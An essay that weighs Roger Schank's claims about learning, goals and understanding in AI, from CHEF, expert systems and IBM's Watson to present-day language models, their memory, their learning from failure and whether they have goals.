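A good argument for the claim about vocabulary is that something has to determine which details of an experience count. When CHEF worked out why the strawberry soufflé had fallen, it ignored the colour of the fruit, because colour doesn't affect whether a soufflé rises. Goals also determine how much explanation is enough. Schank and Leake point out that the owner of a car that runs badly only needs to know whether the trouble will pass or needs a repair, while the mechanic has to find the faulty part.

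The evidence from people is more mixed. Bower and colleagues' students remembered obstacles to a character's goal much better than irrelevant details, as the claim predicts. But the readers of a new story about a hawk and a hunter were reminded of the old one mainly by the characters, even when the plot and its goals had changed. Goals may be the best vocabulary for comparing experiences, even if people more often use another.

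CHEF also shows that a learner can reason about goals and failures without wanting anything. Its goals came from whoever typed in the request, and it did nothing until someone asked. Once it had a goal such as "make a soufflé", it could use that goal to decide what had gone wrong and what to store.

Schank made his other claim, that intelligence needs goals, mainly in two essays for the website Edge. Schank (2008) wrote in *AI?* that an intelligent machine would need "a set of driving goals" that made it see the world differently from an entity with other goals. It would also need a personality that nobody had installed. In the 2014 essay, he drew on his experience of raising two children. He had answered their questions and helped them get what they wanted, but the questions and desires were already their own. He added that a chess computer won't get bored with chess and take up another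 game.

These are fair observations about children, who do ask about things nobody has set them to learn. A learner with its own aims can also find its own failures, while CHEF had to wait for a user to ask for duck dumplings. *What to Know, How to Learn It* (Schank, 1995) gives a further reason for wanting computers to direct their own learning. Knowledge that a learner gains while trying to do something is stored with the procedure it corrects, whereas facts that somebody else supplies have no obvious place to be stored.

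All of this supports the view that a learner needs goals, but it doesn't show that the goals must originate with the learner. People work hard at tasks set by an employer or a teacher, and they learn from their mistakes. Children don't choose to be hungry or curious either. If it matters whether someone else installed a goal, Schank needed to explain why, and he doesn't in either essay.

Schank did not always treat wants as part of the definition of intelligence either. In the 2008 essay, he still believed people could build "very intelligent machines", and he imagined one that knew every shipping accident and its cause but would make a lousy companion. By that standard, a machine can be very intelligent without a personality or wants. The claim makes more sense as a description of how people become intelligent, and of what a machine would need to be like them.

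### Learning by doing

Schank concluded that people learn by pursuing their own goals and making mistakes. He compared school to a wine course with readings, films and a test but nothing to drink. In *Roger Schank on Invisible Learning*, the epilogue to a book on education, he complained that medical courses teach facts and theories before diagnosis, although diagnosis is the skill patients care about most and the one that takes the most practice. He still wanted teaching, but in 1995 he advised learners to demand it after struggling with a task, and then to work out how the lesson applies elsewhere. His institute built an exhibit on these lines, Sickle Cell Counselor, for a science museum in Chicago. Visitors played genetic counsellors advising couples who feared passing on sickle cell disease, and could call up experts on video when they got stuck. They often stayed for up to half an hour,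 far longer than at most exhibits, though this is better evidence of their interest than of how much genetics they learned.

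## How did Schank judge AI by this standard, and how do his judgements look now?

Schank judged machines much as he judged schools. He didn't see much intelligence where somebody else had put in all the facts or rules and nothing changed with use. In 1991, visitors to his institute kept looking at its educational programs and asking where the AI was. Schank decided that they meant one of four things by AI. The first was a "magic bullet", a technique that makes a machine intelligent once you add it. The second was an "inference engine", the part of a commercial program that applies rules. The third, which he called the "gee whiz" view, was anything people hadn't thought a machine could do. The fourth, his own view, was a machine that learns.

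### Chess and expert systems

Chess programs once counted as AI on the gee-whiz view, but by 1991 toy shops sold them and nobody called them AI. The popular explanation was that researchers stopped calling anything AI once it worked. Schank thought chess programs had failed a different test, which was whether the method would also solve the bigger problem behind the small one. He called this scaling up. A program that searches through huge numbers of possible moves probably doesn't play as people do, since people can explain their strategies. It also doesn't help anyone write a program that understands a story. By Schank's standard, it has no knowledge it can use outside the game.

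Because of this test, Schank cared about how a program worked as well as what it did. SHRDLU, a well-known language program by Terry Winograd, handled 31 example sentences. Schank pointed out that anyone could match that performance in a day by pairing 31 strings of text with 31 responses.

But Schank could only guess whether a method would scale up, and he admitted that one of his guesses bothered him. When he came to Yale in 1974, a junior colleague had a program that recognised the spoken numbers one to ten, and Schank supposed that it compared each sound with ten stored prototypes. He decided this wasn't AI, because recognising any English word that way would mean comparing it with hundreds of thousands of prototypes. He thought speech recognition needed a theory of how people understand language. By 1991, he could imagine a computer that simply stored all the words and compared each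 sound with them.

Expert systems were programs that gave advice in a specialist field, such as medicine. Their builders interviewed experts and wrote down what they knew as rules. A part of the program called the inference engine then tested whether the rules led to any conclusion. Schank considered the engine fairly simple software and thought the AI was in finding out what the experts knew and organising it. But investors wanted a product they could sell 100,000 times, so companies sold the engine in a "shell" and left customers to supply the rules.

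Expert systems lacked experience. They did not learn from every case as an expert does, and their rules changed only when somebody edited them. In 2008, Schank added that expert systems got slower as they gained rules, whereas experts get faster as they know more.

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, had already objected to the learning requirement in *The Nature of AI* (1983). He was replying to an article in which Schank wrote that a program that doesn't learn "is no AI program". Bundy said that this would exclude most of the field's work so far, and asked what people should call that work instead. He could make sense of the requirement only as part of a plan to build a complete artificial person, who would also have to "sing and dance". He preferred to define mainstream AI as the study of computational techniques that might produce intelligent behaviour, and he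 wanted researchers to study those techniques both separately and in combination.

Bundy was right about the name of the field, since Schank's definition excluded even his own programs, SAM and FRUMP. But learning, unlike dancing, matters for any job a program does, because a program that repeats its mistakes does that job worse. It makes more sense to treat learning as something a system can do more or less well than as a requirement for calling it AI.

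### Watson and the missing leg

In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat the two most successful champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Schank's favourite evidence against Watson was one wrong answer. Contestants had to name the "anatomical oddity" of George Eyser, a gymnast who won a gold medal on the parallel bars in 1904 (The New Atlantis gives the clue in full). Eyser was missing a leg, but Watson answered "leg". In *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, Schank (2015) argued that Watson could connect "anatomical" with parts of the body but didn't know what an oddity was, and would have had no idea why anyone would care that a gymnast had only one leg.

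Schank misremembered a human opponent's guess as a missing arm. Henry Lieberman, an AI researcher at MIT, reported in *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2* (2011) that Ken Jennings had guessed a missing hand. David Ferrucci, who led the project at IBM, agreed with Schank on the main point. He also blamed the word "oddity", and eWeek's *IBM's Watson Ties for Lead on Jeopardy but Makes Some Doozies* quotes him as saying that the computer wouldn't know a missing leg was "odder than anything else". Lieberman added that Watson couldn't tell whether someone had written a sentence because it was true or because it was surprising. Schank's theory predicts this kind of mistake, since a system with no expectations about gymnasts can't identify what is odd about one.

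Schank also wrote that "Watson depends on Google", which was wrong. According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, the machine played without an internet connection. It did use text from the web, but its builders had gathered it beforehand. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Building Watson* that they started with a collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. A program then found related web pages, cut them into short passages, scored how informative each passage was and added the best ones to the collection.

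"Keyword search" was also too simple a description of Watson. It analysed the grammar of a clue, ran several kinds of search, generated several hundred possible answers and looked for evidence for them. It then estimated how likely the best answer was to be right, and pressed the buzzer only if that estimate was high enough. Ferrucci and his team used more than 100 techniques for this. Their earlier question-answering system, which they spent four weeks adapting to the quiz, got only 13% of a sample of clues right, whereas winning contestants are typically right on 85% to 95% of the questions they answer.

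Ferrucci said he wasn't trying to model the human brain, so Schank was faulting Watson partly for something its builders never attempted. But IBM claimed much more in its advertising than Ferrucci did. In an article for FinTech Futures, *Cognitive computing is not cognitive at all*, Schank attacked the company's statement that systems like Watson "understand, reason, and learn". In one commercial, Watson told Bob Dylan that his main themes were that time passes and love fades. Schank replied that anyone who remembered the 1960s would call Dylan a protest singer, although the songs don't mention Vietnam or civil rights by name. He wrote that reasoning requires goals, plans, some grasp of what other people believe, and past experiences to reason from, and that Watson had none of these.

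Schank's blog post *IBM is at it again; more lies about Watson and AI* (Education Outrage, 2016) discusses a later commercial, in which Watson meets a teacher and says it has read that teaching is the hardest job in the world. Schank asked how Watson would choose that remark from everything it had read containing the word "teacher". To choose well, it would need to know what people are trying to do when they make small talk.

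### "It doesn't know what it is saying"

Schank was nearly as hard on his own programs. In 2015, he was working on one that could offer a user the right story at the right time, as a good friend might. His team had recorded thousands of video stories from experts in fields such as defence, medicine and drug research. People then labelled each story by the points it made, the ideas it refuted, the goals its teller had and the problems that got in the way. "Only people can do this," Schank wrote. The computer matched those labels with a user's question or situation. He thought this was AI and that it copied how people index their memories, but added that the program "doesn't know what it is saying". In his essay for Edge, he wrote that a program he was writing to discuss medical problems also didn't know what it was saying, or what it knew.

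This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote twenty years earlier, when he and Abelson judged listeners only by the stories they told in reply. If a person who chooses well from 10,000 stories has understood, a program that chooses well from thousands would seem to have understood too.

Schank could have answered that the 1995 argument depends on nobody being able to look inside another person's head, whereas a programmer can look inside a program. He could also have said that if understanding means extracting indexes, the people who labelled the videos did most of the understanding. Both answers are reasonable, but they give up the idea that only the response counts. The philosopher John Searle had aimed his Chinese room argument at Schank's programs in 1980, claiming that someone could follow rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and give all the right answers without understanding any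 Chinese.

As the years passed, Schank expected less and less of AI:

| When | What he expected |
|---|---|
| 1970s and 1980s | Machines as smart as people within his lifetime |
| 1999 | He no longer believed that a detailed enough model of human intelligence would produce an intelligent machine |
| 2008 | Nothing like human intelligence in his lifetime or his grandson's, but very capable machines with one speciality each |
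| 2015 | Machines that "are not going to think any time soon", and no useful robot servant in sight |

Schank (1999) gave a reason for his change of mind in the preface to the second edition of *Dynamic Memory*. He wrote that researchers had failed to build a dynamic memory, and that the main trouble was content, not structure. Working out how to organise such a memory was difficult, but they hadn't even begun to acquire what should go in it.

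### Size without labels

Large language models have since acquired that content by a route Schank had dismissed. They learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, and nobody writes scripts for them or labels their stories. In 1991, Schank described the magic-bullet view as the hope that intelligence would come "for free as a byproduct of unanticipated connections". Except for the words "for free", that is a fair description of what happened. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped to solve problems that had long been open.

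Schank also wrote in 1991 that the AI was "in the size", and he was right. He didn't foresee that a machine could get the knowledge from ordinary text without anyone representing it first, which was much the same mistake he made about his colleague's ten spoken numbers. He was also right that AI would take a great deal of unglamorous work. OpenAI credits its model to years of research and large investments in several kinds of training, and people wrote the text it was trained on, which includes their stories.

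His 2008 forecast of separate machines for specialities such as shipping and sales has done worse. GPT-6 Astra handles mathematics, programming, web browsing and office work in a single model. His 2015 argument that machines which "out compute" people are nothing to fear because they have no idea what they are doing also fails. A program that can break into a computer is dangerous whether or not it understands what it is doing, and GPT-6 Astra gets the maximum score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

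Language models also weaken the two answers Schank could have given about his own program. Engineers can inspect every number in a model and still have trouble saying how it reached an answer, so they're in much the same position as one person judging another. Nobody has labelled the stories for the model, so if it replies with an apt one, it did any index extraction involved.

### What people leave unsaid

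Schank objected to word-counting mainly because it missed whatever a speaker left unsaid. He was sure that if you told Watson you were worried about a friend who was buying a lot of sleeping pills, it wouldn't connect this with suicide or suggest going to talk to the friend. Today's chatbots routinely do both. They can also explain why Dylan's songs belong to the protest movement without finding the word "Vietnam" in the lyrics.

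These cases are easy for models now, because people have written a great deal about Dylan and about warning signs of suicide. Working out what matters in a job that nobody has fully described is harder. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context themselves, and the researchers judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, which is far more than Schank expected from statistics but short of what Epoch asks of its employees.

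### Do they remember?

Schank would have found more to criticise in how these systems remember. Once a language model is in use, its developers normally don't change its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. The model can use what you tell it during a conversation, but if you correct a mistake today, it can make the same mistake tomorrow with someone else, much as SAM would have kept predicting a properly cooked hamburger.

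Fixed weights keep a model from having a dynamic memory in Schank's sense, but they don't make it unintelligent. A person who could no longer form new memories might still reason well about the problem in front of her. In 1999, Schank thought the main obstacle was content. Models now have the content, but developers still have to find a good way for it to change with use.

Many developers get around this by giving the model a separate store of notes that it can search later. Some agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) record what they tried and how it turned out, then look up the record when a similar task arrives. This is case-based reasoning, with a language model adapting the old case to the new one. It also has the weakness that Schank spent years on, because a record is useful only if the agent saved the right details and can find them again. When the topic is a haircut,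 a search for similar wording will find other stories about haircuts, but it may well miss the one about the overcooked steak.

A language model can help with that too, since it can read a story and write down the story's goals, problems and lessons, a step Schank had reserved for people in 2015. Kristian Hammond, Schank's former student, who wrote CHEF, argued more broadly for combining the two approaches. He told Lohr, in *In memoriam*, a 2023 obituary of Schank, that language models were the "partner technology" that could make Schank's work real. Hammond isn't a neutral judge, but the idea is sensible. Schank's programs had a plan for organising experience but nobody to label it. Language models can do that labelling, though someone still has to build a system to organise their experience.

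### Do they learn from failure?

Training a language model is a form of learning from failed expectations. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually comes next. The error is larger when that token is more surprising, rising from about 0.7 when *p* is 1/2 to about 4.6 when *p* is 1/100. Training then changes the model's weights slightly to make the right token more likely in that context.

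The model falls short of Schank's standard because it doesn't ordinarily keep the surprising event as an episode it could remember later, and it doesn't explain why its prediction was wrong. The diner misled by a restaurant guide did both, whereas training makes a tiny correction spread over the model's weights. Schank also wanted explanations to prevent hasty generalisations like IPP's about bombings in India. A language model can get by with fewer explanations because it reads far more than IPP did, and later examples correct what it got wrong from early ones.

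Models can also detect mistakes while they work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing the computer scientist Richard Sutton in *Richard Sutton* (2025), described models that start on a mathematics problem, find that their approach is wrong and try another. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things, which is learning from experience, at least for the length of a game.

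They do this less well in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November on tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard for employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They preferred their own output to better work by people, and a learner who is happy with a first draft has no failure to explain. The models also had trouble picking out the key findings, and Schank wrote in 1991 that AI lay partly in "the understanding of what is significant". These results come from one organisation's tasks and don't show whether a better memory would help. The models' training may simply have given them little reason to try again.

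### Do they have goals?

Sutton won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring it rewards. In that interview, he sounded a lot like Schank. He told Patel that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence" and that language models don't have one. He also said that they aren't surprised by what happens, because they predict what a person would say, not what the world will do in response. Patel objected that they learn by predicting the next token and adjusting to the surprise. Sutton replied that a model in training receives the tokens but can't influence them, so predicting them isn't a goal in any substantial sense.

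Patel's better example was models that learn to solve mathematics problems, where an answer can be right or wrong. Sutton accepted that a model could have the goal of finding a proof, and that someone had in some way given it that goal. A user also gave CHEF its goal by asking for a soufflé. But Sutton agrees with Schank only up to a point. Schank started with the stories people tell, whereas Sutton thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, and calls language "a small veneer" on top.

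Language models can reason about goals and, as agents, pursue one over many steps. They don't meet Schank's stricter demand for wants that nobody installed, since their aims come from their training and from what users ask of them. Schank himself didn't always want machines to meet this demand. In 2015, he hoped for a household robot that would understand "you overcooked that again" and learn from the mistake. He wrote that human servants could be annoying because they had needs of their own, and he saw no reason to give a robot any.
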